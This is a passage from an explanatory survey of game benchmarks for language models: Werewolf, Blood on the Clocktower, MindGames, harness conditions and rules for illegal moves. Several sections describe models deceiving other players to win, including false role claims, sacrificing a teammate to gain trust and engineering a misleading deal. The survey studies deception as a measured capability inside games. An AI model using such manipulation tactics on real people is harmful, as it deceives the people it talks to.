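Bailis and colleagues checked the balance of their game by having each of six models play itself five times. For five of the models, the Villagers won two or three of the five games (40 to 60 percent). That is little evidence for any one model, because a game in which Villagers win only 30 percent of the time would produce two or three wins in five games 44 percent of the time. But such a game would produce that result for all five models less than 2 percent of the time, so together the results suggest that the sides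 were fairly even.

Clocktower Radio, a website that ranks models on the game Blood on the Clocktower, has two models play a game, then swap sides and play again, much like duplicate hands in poker. According to Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026), the Drunk has received the same false role in both games only since 15 April, and the two games have had the same random seed only since 17 April. The Drunk is a good player who wrongly believes that they have another role, so a different false role could change the information available to the good team.

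### Who speaks, and when

Knowing when to speak is a skill in real conversation, and a game with a fixed speaking order doesn't test it. In Werewolf Arena, each model bids for the next turn on a scale from 0 (prefers to listen) to 4 (has been addressed directly and must respond). The highest bidder speaks, and ties usually go to a player whom the last speaker mentioned. In one game, after the Seer exposed a Werewolf called Ginger, she and the other Werewolf both bid 4 to defend her, while the rest of the village bid 0 or 2.

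Foaster uses a more rigid system. Each day has three rounds, and in each round a player can speak once or pass. Speakers first choose whether to defend themselves, attack someone or give a neutral analysis. Defences come first, then attacks, then analysis. Foaster also added the election of a mayor, who breaks tied votes, because players otherwise have almost nothing to discuss on the first day.

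In Werewolf Arena, where models bid for turns to speak, Bailis and colleagues report that GPT-4 spoke more than Gemini 1.5 Pro in both roles when the two played each other. GPT-4's Werewolves spoke 3.13 times per round and Gemini's 1.75 times, while GPT-4's Villagers spoke 6.25 times and Gemini's 4.86. But each debate has eight speeches, so the opposing teams' counts add up to eight (3.13 + 4.86 and 1.75 + 6.25, allowing for rounding), and one team's count determines the other's. The figures therefore don't show whether GPT-4 was talkative in both roles or only one.

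### Separating private thoughts from public speech

A lying agent needs to keep its reasoning hidden from the other players. If the harness showed a Werewolf's reasoning to the group, the Werewolf would be exposed, and its loss wouldn't measure the model's ability to lie. In Foaster's benchmark, every public message comes with private thoughts that only the researchers read.

These private thoughts also help distinguish lies from mistakes. A player who accuses an innocent person may be lying or just wrong, and the public message looks the same in both cases. Hugo's reasoning about the Witch shows that his claim was deliberate. The method is imperfect because a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what led to its move.

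Researchers can also measure whether a message persuaded anyone. After each speech in Werewolf Arena, the harness polls every player on how they would vote, then discards the answers so that they don't affect the game. In one debate, the Seer accused a Werewolf called Derek, and the village split over whether to believe her. Derek invented a role for himself and accused someone else, which made one undecided Villager suspicious of him. The Doctor still suspected the Seer and changed sides only after another player supported her. Foaster also records voting intentions before and after each message.

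### Werewolf Arena in 2024

Bailis and colleagues, who work at Google, tested three of Google's Gemini models and three GPT models. Within each family, every pair of models played ten games, five on each side, and the best model from each family met in a ten-game final. Gemini 1.5 Pro beat GPT-4, doing especially well as Villagers. They suggest that GPT-4's long, formal messages made it look suspicious, and they acknowledge that ten games are too few to establish a difference.

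The figures for the Seer are more useful because they separate finding a Werewolf from convincing others. Gemini 1.5 Pro read the game records and identified each time a Seer revealed a role.

| Model | Reveals that named a Werewolf | Of those, village believed the Seer | Reveals that got the Seer voted out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.1% | 54.5% | 5.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 26.7% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
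| Gemini Flash | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 55.0% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 38.5% | 20.0% | 23.1% |

Bailis and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were believed most often because their Seers waited longer before revealing what they knew. The table doesn't support this well, because Gemini Pro's Seers were believed more often than GPT-4's even though they revealed their information almost immediately. But Gemini Pro played at most 15 games as Villagers, so its 75 percent rate can only mean three cases out of four.

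All of these models are long out of date, but designers still use much of the method, and Foaster built its benchmark on it.

### Separate scores for lying and detecting

Foaster's first round-robin had seven models, with ten matches per pair and 60 per model. It gave each model one Elo rating as a wolf and another as a villager, and the overall rating is their average. These were the top three:

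| Model | Overall | As wolf | As villager | Matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1492 | 1508 | 1476 | 96.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1261 | 1163 | 1360 | 63.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1188 | 1103 | 1273 | 51.7% |

GPT-5 won 58 of its 60 matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro was good at resisting manipulation but ordinary at manipulating others. As a wolf, it did about as well as Kimi-K2, which had a rating of 1168 and finished outside the top three. An overall score would not have shown the difference between Gemini's two skills.

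According to the technology news site The Decoder, GPT-5's deception succeeded 93 percent of the time on both the first and second days, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate fell from 60 to 44 percent and Kimi-K2's from 53 to 30. Foaster attributes the declines to players having more information on the second day, which makes lies harder to maintain. Another possible reason is that a team that does badly on the first day often loses a wolf, and the survivor has to lie alone on the second.

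The models also played the wolf in several distinct styles. When the real Seer exposed Grok 4 as a wolf, Grok 4 claimed to be the Seer and accused the real one. Its partner backed it up, and the last undecided villager, played by OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, voted out the real Seer. A later version of the benchmark added newer models, including Grok 4 Fast, whose rating of 1242 as a wolf was well above Grok 4's 1134. In one game, Grok 4 Fast had just become mayor when the Seer correctly named it as a wolf. It never addressed the accusation but complained that the Seer was being hasty and dividing the village, and the village voted the Seer out.

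Win rates on each side need a baseline before anyone can compare them. In May 2026, Clocktower Radio listed these eight models at the top of its rankings:

| Model | Rating | Wins on the good team | Wins on the evil team |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 1737 ± 72 | 83% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1712 ± 73 | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 1699 ± 57 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1697 ± 70 | 77% | 48% |
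| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1691 ± 62 | 81% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1684 ± 77 | 67% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, low reasoning | 1681 ± 53 | 79% | 52% |
| GLM 5.1 | 1666 ± 66 | 71% | 57% |

All eight models won more often as the good team, averaging 75 percent of games compared with 55 percent as the evil team. This is probably because the site's version of the game favours the good team, not because all eight are better at detecting lies than at telling them. Comparing the models within a column is more informative. DeepSeek V4 Pro was sixth overall but won the most games as the evil team, while MiMo-V2.5-Pro was first overall mainly because of its play on the good team.

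The first and eighth ratings are only 71 points apart, about one model's margin of error. Clocktower Radio had earlier shown Kimi K2.6 winning 74 percent of the games it played on the evil team, when the model had played only 34 matches.

A model might also score low on the evil team because it is reluctant to lie rather than unskilled.

### Werewolf in Game Arena

Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf to Game Arena in February 2026, along with poker. Kelly describes Werewolf as the platform's first team game played entirely in natural language. According to Kelly, the game tests whether a model can detect manipulation as a villager and how well it can deceive as a werewolf, in a setting where nobody gets hurt.

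The leaderboard from 22 January 2026 gave each model an equilibrium rating, a score based on game theory, and its average cost per game. Gemini 3 Pro came first and Gemini 3 Flash second. Kelly says they noticed when players' votes didn't match their public claims and used this to win over teammates. As in Werewolf Arena, a Google model came first in a Google benchmark, although Game Arena's rankings are public and include other companies' models. The results predate Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, which show the year's progress in the largest recent tournament.

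### The Blood on the Clocktower tournament

That tournament uses Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. According to Clocktower Radio's *How It Works*, it differs from Werewolf in that every player has a unique role with its own ability and dead players can keep talking. The evil team includes one Demon and one or more Minions, and its members know each other. Each day the group votes on whom to execute, and each night the Demon secretly kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon.

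The abilities add a kind of uncertainty that Werewolf mostly lacks. A good player's information can be false because an evil player has tampered with it, or just because of how the roles work, so an honest player may confidently say something untrue.

For *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) spent about $20,000 in model fees building a harness and running games. The rankings come from 386 games, each between a good team made up of copies of one model and an evil team made up of copies of another.

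GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the best player, about 430 Elo points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. Under Elo's standard formula, that gap means an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−430/400)), or 92 percent. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, reports a gap of 580 points between Astra and GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March, which means an expected win rate of 97 percent. GPT-5.4 was therefore about 150 points behind Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI overtook that model with Astra six months later.

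OpenAI's models have an advantage mainly when they play on the good team. According to Blanco, they are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence, while on the evil team they are almost equal to Anthropic's. The tournament's website has published 538 games with every player's reasoning, more than the 386 used for the rankings, so outsiders can check such claims.

### A Demon who gained trust by accusing a teammate

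In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the evil team and Claude Opus 5.5 the good team. It went like this:

1. The Demon, called Harper, pretended to be the Investigator, a good role that gets information about who might be evil.
2. One of the Minions, Alex, was the Baron, whose ability works even if the Baron is dead. In a private message, Alex called himself "expendable" and suggested that Harper accuse him.
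3. Harper did, and the good players executed Alex.
4. A good player with the role of Undertaker, which reveals the role of an executed player, announced that Alex really had been the Baron.
5. The good team concluded that Harper was a real Investigator. Harper became the most trusted player and killed the others night after night until the evil team won.

The plan worked because the good team had two pieces of evidence that seemed independent. The Undertaker was honest and had true information, but the evil team had decided what the Undertaker would find.

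Suppose that, before such a confirmation, the good team thinks Harper is equally likely to be a real or a fake Investigator, and that a real one always accuses the right person. How much the confirmation should count then depends on how often a fake Investigator would accuse a teammate.

| How often a fake Investigator accuses a teammate | Chance that Harper is real, after the confirmation |
|---|---|
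| Never | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 67% |
| Always | 50% |

If evil teams never sacrifice anyone, the good team should trust Harper completely, but that trust gives evil teams a reason to start sacrificing players. If they always do it, the confirmation is worthless and the evil team loses a vote for nothing. As with bluffing in Kuhn poker, each side does worse if it is predictable. The evil team lost especially little by sacrificing the Baron because his ability didn't require him to be alive.

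### The heiress and the Saint

In the second game that Patel describes, Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team against Claude Opus 4.6. One of the good players, Harper, was the Saint. If the group executes the Saint, the evil team wins immediately. Harper had helped the village corner Jules, who was the Demon.

One of the Minions would become the new Demon if Jules died. She reasoned privately that the village couldn't know this, so she joined in the accusations and proposed a deal. The group would execute Jules, and if the game didn't end, they would conclude that Harper had lied about being the Saint and execute Harper next. Harper thought this was fair. Jules used his last words to hold the village to the deal.

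Under the deal, the game's continuation counted as proof that Jules was innocent. Suppose the village was 80 percent sure that Jules was the Demon and thought there was a 25 percent chance that a Minion could replace him. The game would continue if Jules was innocent (20 percent) or if he was the Demon and had a successor (80% × 25% = 20 percent). These cases are equally likely, so the game's continuation would be no reason to risk executing a claimed Saint, which loses the game at once if the claim is true.

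Patel says the games also show the limits of current models in long-range strategy and reasoning, though he says newer models have much better long-term coherence. Harper's acceptance looks like an example, since the Saint agreed to a condition without working out what else could trigger it. That decision came from the older model, but in the first game the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 also trusted a story that one more step of reasoning would have put in doubt.

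The evil teams' successes are also weaker evidence of long-range planning than they seem. Both schemes began when someone noticed an opportunity during the game, and they needed only a few further steps. Noticing an opportunity and adjusting a story to fit it is a different skill from preparing a false identity on the first night and choosing every later claim and killing to support it. To test for long-range planning, a designer could ask the evil players for a written plan at the start and compare it with what they do several days later.

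### What teams of copies can show

Giving a whole team to one model makes the results easy to interpret, since no model loses because of a weak teammate. Each game also produces a stronger signal than one in which the tested model has a single seat among eight. But the score then measures how well a model works with itself, and copies may coordinate more easily than strangers. A copy is likely to understand a vague hint or expect the same plan, since it would have thought of it too. Alex's offer to be sacrificed needed a partner who saw its value immediately and would reliably play along. The tournament doesn't test whether Astra would conspire as well with a different model or a person.

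Similarity can also hurt a team. In one of Foaster's games, Grok 4 played both wolves. One wolf got only two votes in the mayor election, its own and its partner's, and the two kept defending each other. The villagers, played by Qwen3, noticed and eliminated one, and the Witch poisoned the other. On the good side, copies of one model may all make the same mistake, so four players who agree may be hardly more reliable than one. A group of human players would be more likely to include someone who doubts Harper.

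Writing style can also distort tests of lie detection by giving away the teams when one model plays all the good players and another plays all the evil ones. If six players write like Gemini and two write like GPT-4, a player who notices this can find the Werewolves without spotting a single lie. Bailis and colleagues saw signs of this in Werewolf Arena, where both models seemed good at using differences in style to identify the other team. The same could happen in the Clocktower tournament, which divides the seats in the same way.

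Games in which one model plays both teams are a useful comparison because style can't reveal who is evil. If a model detects liars much better when they are a different model than when they are its own copies, style may be part of the reason, although the other model may also just be a worse liar. Another option is to put both models on both teams, with each playing two of the four evil players and half of the good ones. Style then doesn't reveal who is evil either, and each model has to cooperate with the other. But the two models share every win, so a designer would need many more games to tell which one contributed more.

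## Equal conditions for every model and the handling of illegal moves

Two models can play the same game under different conditions. One may get a record of past moves, a calculator or more time to think, while the other gets none of these. The ranking then reflects the conditions as well as the models. A designer should fix the following for every model and publish them with the results:

| Condition | How it can change a ranking |
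|---|---|
| Rules text | The wording can encourage aggressive or cautious play |
| Strategy hints | They help a model that lacks the idea and can mislead one that already plays well |
| Reply format | A strict format turns some sensible moves into illegal ones |
| Memory | A model with no record of earlier turns has only the current position to go on |
| Tools | Code can count cards, check rules and draw random numbers reliably |
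| Reasoning effort | Some models gain much more than others from thinking longer |
| Token limit | A long reply can stop before it reaches the move |
| Temperature | This setting controls how random the model's choice of words is, which affects both slips and predictability |
| Model version | A provider can change the model behind an unchanged name |

### Wording and strategy hints

*MEMO* tested the effect of prompt wording in three-round Kuhn poker. Its five prompts have the same rules and moves but present the game as a gladiator fight, a technical system, a spiritual retreat, a friendly game night or a spy mission. Six models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, played a round-robin tournament with each prompt.

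The experiment compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau. Six models form 15 pairs, so tau is the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by 15. Identical rankings score 1, and swapping two neighbours gives (14 − 1)/15 = 0.87. The scores varied widely, and models often changed places when only the prompt had changed.

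Part of this may be luck, because three rounds of Kuhn poker is a short match and *MEMO* reports no repeat of the same prompt for comparison. The wording may also have pushed models towards betting or folding, since the gladiator prompt calls for "RUTHLESS tactical brilliance" and the spiritual one describes folding as wisdom. A designer can separate luck from the effect of wording by running one prompt twice before trying a reworded one.

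*lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests 13 models on six video games, instead uses a program to search for the prompt with the best average score across the tested models. In the number puzzle 2048, this cut the variation between starting prompts by 34 to 64 percent. The prompt with the best average can still suit some models better than others.

Hints can narrow the gap between a weak model and a strong one. *MEMO* had GPT-4o mini play against itself and write down what it learned, then gave these notes to two other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the weaker one, improved in all three games, including a gain of 35 points in a negotiation game. Grok 4 Fast without reasoning gained 23 points in that game, but lost 8 in the card game Briscola and 6 in Kuhn poker, where it already played fairly well.

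### Reply format, memory and tools

In the MindGames version of Colonel Blotto, an agent had to write its troop allocation in a fixed pattern of letters and numbers. One agent, from the team Odyssean, forfeited 77 of its 79 games in the final stage by giving illegal replies, nearly all of which were probably unreadable. The same agent won 41 percent of its games of Codenames, a word game with a different reply format. Its Blotto score is therefore very weak evidence of how well it divides troops.

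The evidence on memory is mixed. RLGaming, another MindGames team, built a Secret Mafia agent from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It reported these win rates:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Basic agent | 21.7% |
| With a better prompt | 25.0% |
| With memory and guesses about each player's role added | 16.7% |
| With the same memory, after training | 45.0% |

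The training used more than 10,000 examples from games played by a larger model, gpt-oss-120B. All four win rates are consistent with 60 games per version, with 13, 15, 10 and 27 wins. If each version did play 60 games, the drop from 15 to 10 wins after adding memory could be chance, but the rise from 10 to 27 after training is too large to be chance. Team Tungsten also found that Qwen3-8B played worse when it had to decide for itself what to remember.

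In *MEMO*, however, memory helped without any training. It raised GPT-4o mini's average win rate across three games from 23.8 to 34.2 percent, mostly because its win rate in Briscola rose from 0.3 to 26.3 percent. One likely reason is that the notes in *MEMO* held general lessons from earlier games, whereas the MindGames agents had to keep notes on a game in progress. Designers should therefore publish what the memory contains, who writes it and whether it carries over between games.

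*lmgame-Bench* tested aids on a larger scale. Its perception aid turns the screen image into text, such as a list of objects and their positions. Its memory aid shows recent moves and written lessons about past mistakes. With the aids, 86.7 percent of runs beat a player that moves at random, compared with 60 percent without them.

| Model | Candy Crush, no aids | Candy Crush, both aids | Sokoban, no aids | Sokoban, both aids |
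|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 106 | 647 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 111 | 487 | 1.3 | 5.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 126 | 484 | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 177 | 416 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 147 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random moves | 117 | | 0.0 | |

Without aids, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best Candy Crush score and o3 did no better than random play. With aids, o3 came first and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell behind the three models above it in the table. The o3 figures come from a single run, so its exact lead is uncertain. o3 also wrote the lessons for the memory aid, so the other models' aided scores include some help from a competitor.

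The two aids also had different effects. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, o4-mini's whole gain came from the perception aid. In 2048, memory alone raised GPT-4o from 70 to 107, while perception alone raised it only to 73. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) also switches such aids on and off one at a time and reports that their contributions differ. Most card and conversation games already present the position in text, so memory probably matters more than perception in those games.

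Tools can replace a skill that the benchmark is supposed to test. The MindGames team STARS let its agent write and run code to calculate legal Blotto allocations, which improved its results by 22 percent over a version without code. A random-number tool would have a similar effect in a test of mixed strategies, as it did for two of Foster's models.

### Reasoning effort, token limits, temperature and version

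Longer reasoning cut GPT-5.4's poker losses by more than two thirds in the GTO Wizard benchmark. But more elaborate reasoning procedures don't always help more. Costarelli and colleagues got better results by asking models to reason step by step than by using a separate planning procedure.

Companies label effort differently, so identical settings may not exist. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, tested 12 combinations of model and harness on ten strategy board games and published the setting for each. The GPT-5.6 models ran at "xhigh", the DeepSeek and Qwen models at "max" and GLM-5.2 at "high", while Kimi-K2.7-Code is listed as "none". A designer can run every model at its highest setting or give them all the same budget in tokens or dollars, but these are different tests.

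A token limit can affect the same model differently in different harnesses. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a programming benchmark, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another. In a game, a reply that reaches the limit before it contains a move becomes an illegal move, so a designer should publish how often this happened.

The MindGames team In2AI entered the same trained models at several temperatures, which gives a rough measure of temperature's effect. In Colonel Blotto, one model was rated 42.0 at temperature 1.0 and 40.9 at 0.6, and another was rated 41.6 and 41.3. Each rating had an uncertainty of about 1.5 points, so there is no clear difference. Temperature could matter more against an opponent that studies past moves, because a very low setting makes a model's choices easier to predict.

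Many model names include a date that identifies the exact version. Zhang, Li and colleagues, for example, list DeepSeek V4 Pro with the suffix 0813 but GPT-5.6 Sol without a date. For an undated model, the dates of the games are the next best record of the version used.

### The bare model or its best harness

Evaluators who fix all these conditions must still choose the settings. They can use one simple harness for every model, which shows how the models compare in that harness, or give each model the harness that suits it best, which shows what a user could achieve with that model. The two approaches can produce very different results.

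Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the effect of the harness in the card game Splendor, where players buy cards that make later purchases cheaper. They ran Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Max in two harnesses, OpenCode and Alibaba's own Qwen Code, with the same shuffles, seats and opponents. The model finished ahead of 33.3 percent of its opponents in OpenCode and 91.7 percent in Qwen Code.

The Qwen Code harness did better in all six matched set-ups. If the harness made no difference, all six would favor the same harness by chance about 3 percent of the time. But the study made four such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the figure to 12.5 percent. Zhang, Li and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, treat the result as a reason to repeat the experiment.

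In the main tournament, the Qwen Code harness was 41.7 points better than OpenCode in one game and 33.3 points worse in another. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged almost the same in OpenCode as in Codex, its developer's own harness. In a separate experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash beat Qwen3.8-Flash by 58.3 to 33.3 percent in OpenCode but trailed it by 58.3 to 63.9 percent in Qwen Code. The margins of error in that experiment are wide enough that the reversal could be due to chance.

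Researchers disagree about how much harnesses matter in other kinds of task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, argue that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice between leading models. In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 percent of the tasks in a programming benchmark with a standard harness and 55.4 percent with Claude Code, while six leading models in the standard harness were within 4.9 points of each other.

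Other experiments with programming tasks found smaller effects. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) report that changing the harness moved success rates by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest of these differences was clearly more than chance. The choice of harness changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. The main effect in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* was also on cost.

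Findings also differ on which models are most sensitive to a change of harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites a comparison in which weaker models reacted more strongly. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), which tests long tasks in several languages, some of the strongest models reacted, while GLM-5.1's success rate stayed between 78.1 and 79.0 percent in four harnesses. No harness was best for every model.

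Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend either using one published harness for all models or testing every model in several harnesses and publishing all the results. The second is better if the budget allows, because a ranking that holds in several harnesses is more likely to reflect the models. A designer should also run each harness without a language model where possible. In the PokerSkill experiment, the rules without a model played as well as GPT-5.5 with an ordinary prompt.

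### The MindGames competition

MindGames tested agents with their teams' own harnesses. According to *MINDGAMES*, the 944 agents from 76 teams played 29,571 games in total. Besides Colonel Blotto, there were three games:

- In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, three players talk and then secretly choose whether to cooperate with or defect against each opponent, over five rounds. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0.
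- In Codenames, two teams of two compete to find their own words on a board of 25. One partner knows which words belong to the team and gives one-word clues, and the other guesses. Guessing the "assassin" word loses the game.
- In Secret Mafia, two mafia members play against a doctor, a detective and two ordinary villagers.

Secret Mafia had its own ranking, and the other three games shared one. Each ranking had an Efficient division for open-weight models with up to 9 billion parameters and an Unlimited division for any model. From July to October 2025, teams could change their agents at any time, and an agent could raise its rating by repeatedly beating the organisers' weak practice agents. For the final stage, from 24 October to 10 November, the organisers froze the qualified agents and reset all ratings. They required at least 50 games of Secret Mafia and 30 of each other game.

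The most surprising result was In2AI's. Its version of Qwen3-8B, which the team had trained on the competition's games, won the three-game ranking in both divisions. In the Unlimited division, it finished above agents that used GPT-5 with prompts but no special training. These are the ratings of the top two:

| Agent | Colonel Blotto | Prisoner's Dilemma | Codenames | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
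| In2AI, trained 8-billion-parameter model | 44.5 | 39.5 | 29.9 | 38.0 |
| RLGaming, GPT-5 with a prompt for each game | 46.0 | 34.9 | 30.4 | 37.1 |

GPT-5 was slightly ahead in two of the three games, but the small model won overall because of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its lead of 0.9 is smaller than the uncertainty, so the two agents appear about equally good, which is still remarkable for such a small model.

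In2AI trained its model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Its software checked that every reply followed the required format and the game's rules, and recorded who was responsible when a game ended early. The model lost reward for its own illegal moves, but the team excluded moves from training when they had no result to learn from, such as a good clue followed by a partner's unreadable guess. Its practice opponents included GPT-5, the model its main rivals used.

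Most of the other leading agents in the Unlimited division relied on prompts and harnesses. Phoebus, the team whose agent came first in that division's Secret Mafia game, used one copy of GPT-5 mini to assess the situation and another to choose the move. In the team's tests, the win rate rose from 15 percent with a minimal prompt to 70 percent with this system. The separate rates for each side suggest that each test had only 20 games, but an increase from 3 wins to 14 is unlikely to be due to chance.

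An agent could even play without a language model. Team GB used language models as teachers to train a network with only 6.8 million parameters. The network won 78.4 percent of 1,000 Blotto games in the team's own tests.

### Four rules for illegal moves

An illegal move is a reply that the engine can't read or that breaks the rules. Game engines deal with them in four main ways:

| Rule | Example | Effect on the results |
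|---|---|---|
| Replace the move | In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the engine plays "cooperate" instead | The game continues, but the error may disappear from the statistics |
| Allow a retry | In Blotto, a second illegal reply in a row loses the match | Isolated slips cost little, but repeated misunderstandings still lose |
| Forfeit | In Codenames, an illegal clue ends the game at once | One slip outweighs everything else the player did |
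| Penalise within the game | In Cattle Trade, a player who overbids must show everyone their money | The error has a cost, but the game remains a contest |

Whether a model gets a retry after an illegal move can affect its results more than its strategy does. Suppose an agent sends an illegal reply 3 percent of the time, and a match needs nine replies. Without a retry, the agent forfeits 1 − 0.97⁹ ≈ 24 percent of its matches. With one retry per reply, it forfeits less than 1 percent if errors happen independently. A retry helps much less if the model has misunderstood the format, because it will probably make the same mistake again.

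Replacing an illegal move with a legal one isn't neutral. Against two defectors, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma scores 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. When the engine substitutes "cooperate", the broken agent therefore scores 2 points less than if it had defected, and each opponent gets 5 points instead of 1.

In a team game, forfeits also affect players who did nothing wrong. An illegal clue in Codenames, for example, makes the clue-giver's partner lose too. In Secret Mafia, the engine silently corrects an illegal night action by the detective or doctor but removes a player who sends two illegal votes in a row.

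Another approach is to give the model a list of legal moves to choose from, as Zhang, Li and colleagues did. They also turned off automatic retries and replacement moves. A list prevents many errors but removes part of the challenge when finding a legal move is difficult, as with clues in Codenames.

Benchmarks also need a rule for slow replies. The MindGames organisers discarded games in which a player ran out of time, so an agent's timeouts never counted against it. Sometimes the harness is at fault. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a mismatch between the software in two harnesses and in the grading program spoiled 13 attempts.

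### How errors distorted the MindGames rankings

In the final stage, 50.3 percent of Secret Mafia games contained at least one error. RLGaming's agent, which won the Efficient division, made errors in only 4 of its 130 games, but its opponents made errors in 129 of them, and an opponent forfeited in 61. *MINDGAMES* concludes that agents could rise in the ranking simply by surviving while others failed.

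A few agents made many of the errors. The seven agents in the Efficient division filled 798 seats in 133 six-player games. The fifth-ranked agent, from the team Order of the Phoenix, played in 132 of these games and made errors in 111. It won only 13.6 percent of its games.

But avoiding errors doesn't explain the order at the top. Odyssean's agent made no errors in 106 games and finished third, with a win rate of 46.2 percent. Tungsten's made errors in 10 of its 132 games and finished second, with 64.4 percent. It is hard to tell whether skill at lying and detecting lies explains the difference, because almost every game they played contained an error by some player.

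Colonel Blotto had a similar problem lower in its ranking. The top three agents in the Efficient division never forfeited, and only 6 of their 446 games ended because an opponent made an error. The fourth-ranked agent, from the team Corleone, won 73 of its 183 games, but 71 of these wins were forfeits by Odyssean's agent. Corleone's agent therefore won only about 2 of the 112 games it played to the end.

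*MINDGAMES* proposes a warning rule for such cases. If more than about 30 percent of games contain errors, and games that end early typically do so before half their expected length, the ranking mainly shows which agents survive other agents' failures. This is how the rule applies to the final stage:

| Game | Games with an error | Early endings came after | Usual length | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
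| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | None | 5 rounds | No |
| Colonel Blotto | 8.5% | 3 to 4 turns | Up to 9 rounds | No |
| Codenames | 38.6% | 3 to 4 turns | 6.5 turns on average | Borderline |
| Secret Mafia | 50.3% | Fewer than 3 turns | 8 to 12 turns | Yes |

For Codenames, 3 to 4 turns is about half the average game length. That average includes games that ended early, so complete games are longer and the warning probably applies. *MINDGAMES* treats Codenames as an intermediate case, in which the ranking reflects both skill and the ability to avoid illegal clues.

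The Prisoner's Dilemma passes partly because its engine replaces every illegal move, so no game could end early and the error rate is a poor measure of how often agents sent bad replies. Colonel Blotto passes as a whole, yet 39 percent of Corleone's games ended because of an opponent's error. Applying the rule to each agent as well as to each game would be safer. The thresholds also come from the same four games they are used to judge, so other benchmarks should treat them as rough guides.

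*MINDGAMES* recommends publishing the number of error-free games and how often each agent and its opponents forfeited. A designer could also recalculate the ranking without the games that ended through errors. This second ranking can't replace the first, since it would leave out some losses of an agent that sends illegal replies mainly in difficult positions.

### The mafia's advantage

In Secret Mafia, agents consistently won more often as mafia than in their other roles, while no role in Codenames had a clear advantage. The gap was extreme for RLGaming's Unlimited agent. In the team's tests, successive versions won 88 to 96 percent of games as mafia, but on the village side they won only 16 percent at first and 60 percent after improvements.

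As in Werewolf, an agent's total depends partly on how often it gets each role, so *MINDGAMES* recommends also publishing win rates for each role.

Anyone recalculating these rates from the published games should also account for missing players. The data leave out anyone who never made a move, such as a villager killed on the first night. In the final stage, this removed about one Secret Mafia seat in nine.

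### A frozen set of opponents

The organisers also released the MindGames Reference Set (MG-Ref), so that later agents can play opponents from the 2025 competition. It contains seven agents from the Efficient division, of which three are for the three-game ranking and four are for Secret Mafia. The organisers chose agents with high ratings and relatively few errors.

A new agent plays 198 games: 30 of Colonel Blotto, 36 of the Prisoner's Dilemma, 36 of Codenames and 96 of Secret Mafia. The schedule rotates seats and opponents, and fixed random seeds give every new agent the same set-ups. Only the new agent's rating changes, so researchers who test different agents separately can compare their results. Each agent's report includes the errors that it and its opponents made.

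*MINDGAMES* reports that the three general opponents made no fatal errors in 1,061 games of Blotto and the Prisoner's Dilemma. A fatal error is impossible in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which accounts for 615 of those games, so only the 446 Blotto games are evidence that the opponents avoid such errors. In Codenames, one of the three, from STARS, gave illegal clues in 17 of 69 games, so a new agent will still win some games by forfeit.

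The margin of error for the win rate is about 18 percentage points in Blotto, 16 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Codenames, and 10 in Secret Mafia, so an agent that wins 60 percent of its Blotto games may be no better than the reference agents. Secret Mafia needs six players, so each game uses one of the four reference agents twice. *MINDGAMES* warns that the result is not comparable with the original ranking.

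The set will also become less useful as models improve. All seven opponents use models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 may beat them too easily for the results to show which is better. Because the opponents are public and never change, a team could also train an agent to exploit their patterns of play.

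## Turning game results into a ranking

Once every model has played under the same conditions, a benchmark has to turn hundreds of results into a ranking. The choice of method can move a model by several places, and some methods give unreliable rankings when wins form a circle, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Win rate and average score

A player's win rate is its wins divided by its games, with a draw usually counted as half a win. Its average score is its total score divided by its games. The win rate doesn't reflect the size of each win or loss, while a few very large results can determine the average. For example, a poker player who wins 10 chips in each of nine hands and loses 100 in the tenth has a win rate of 90 percent and an average score of −1 chip per hand.

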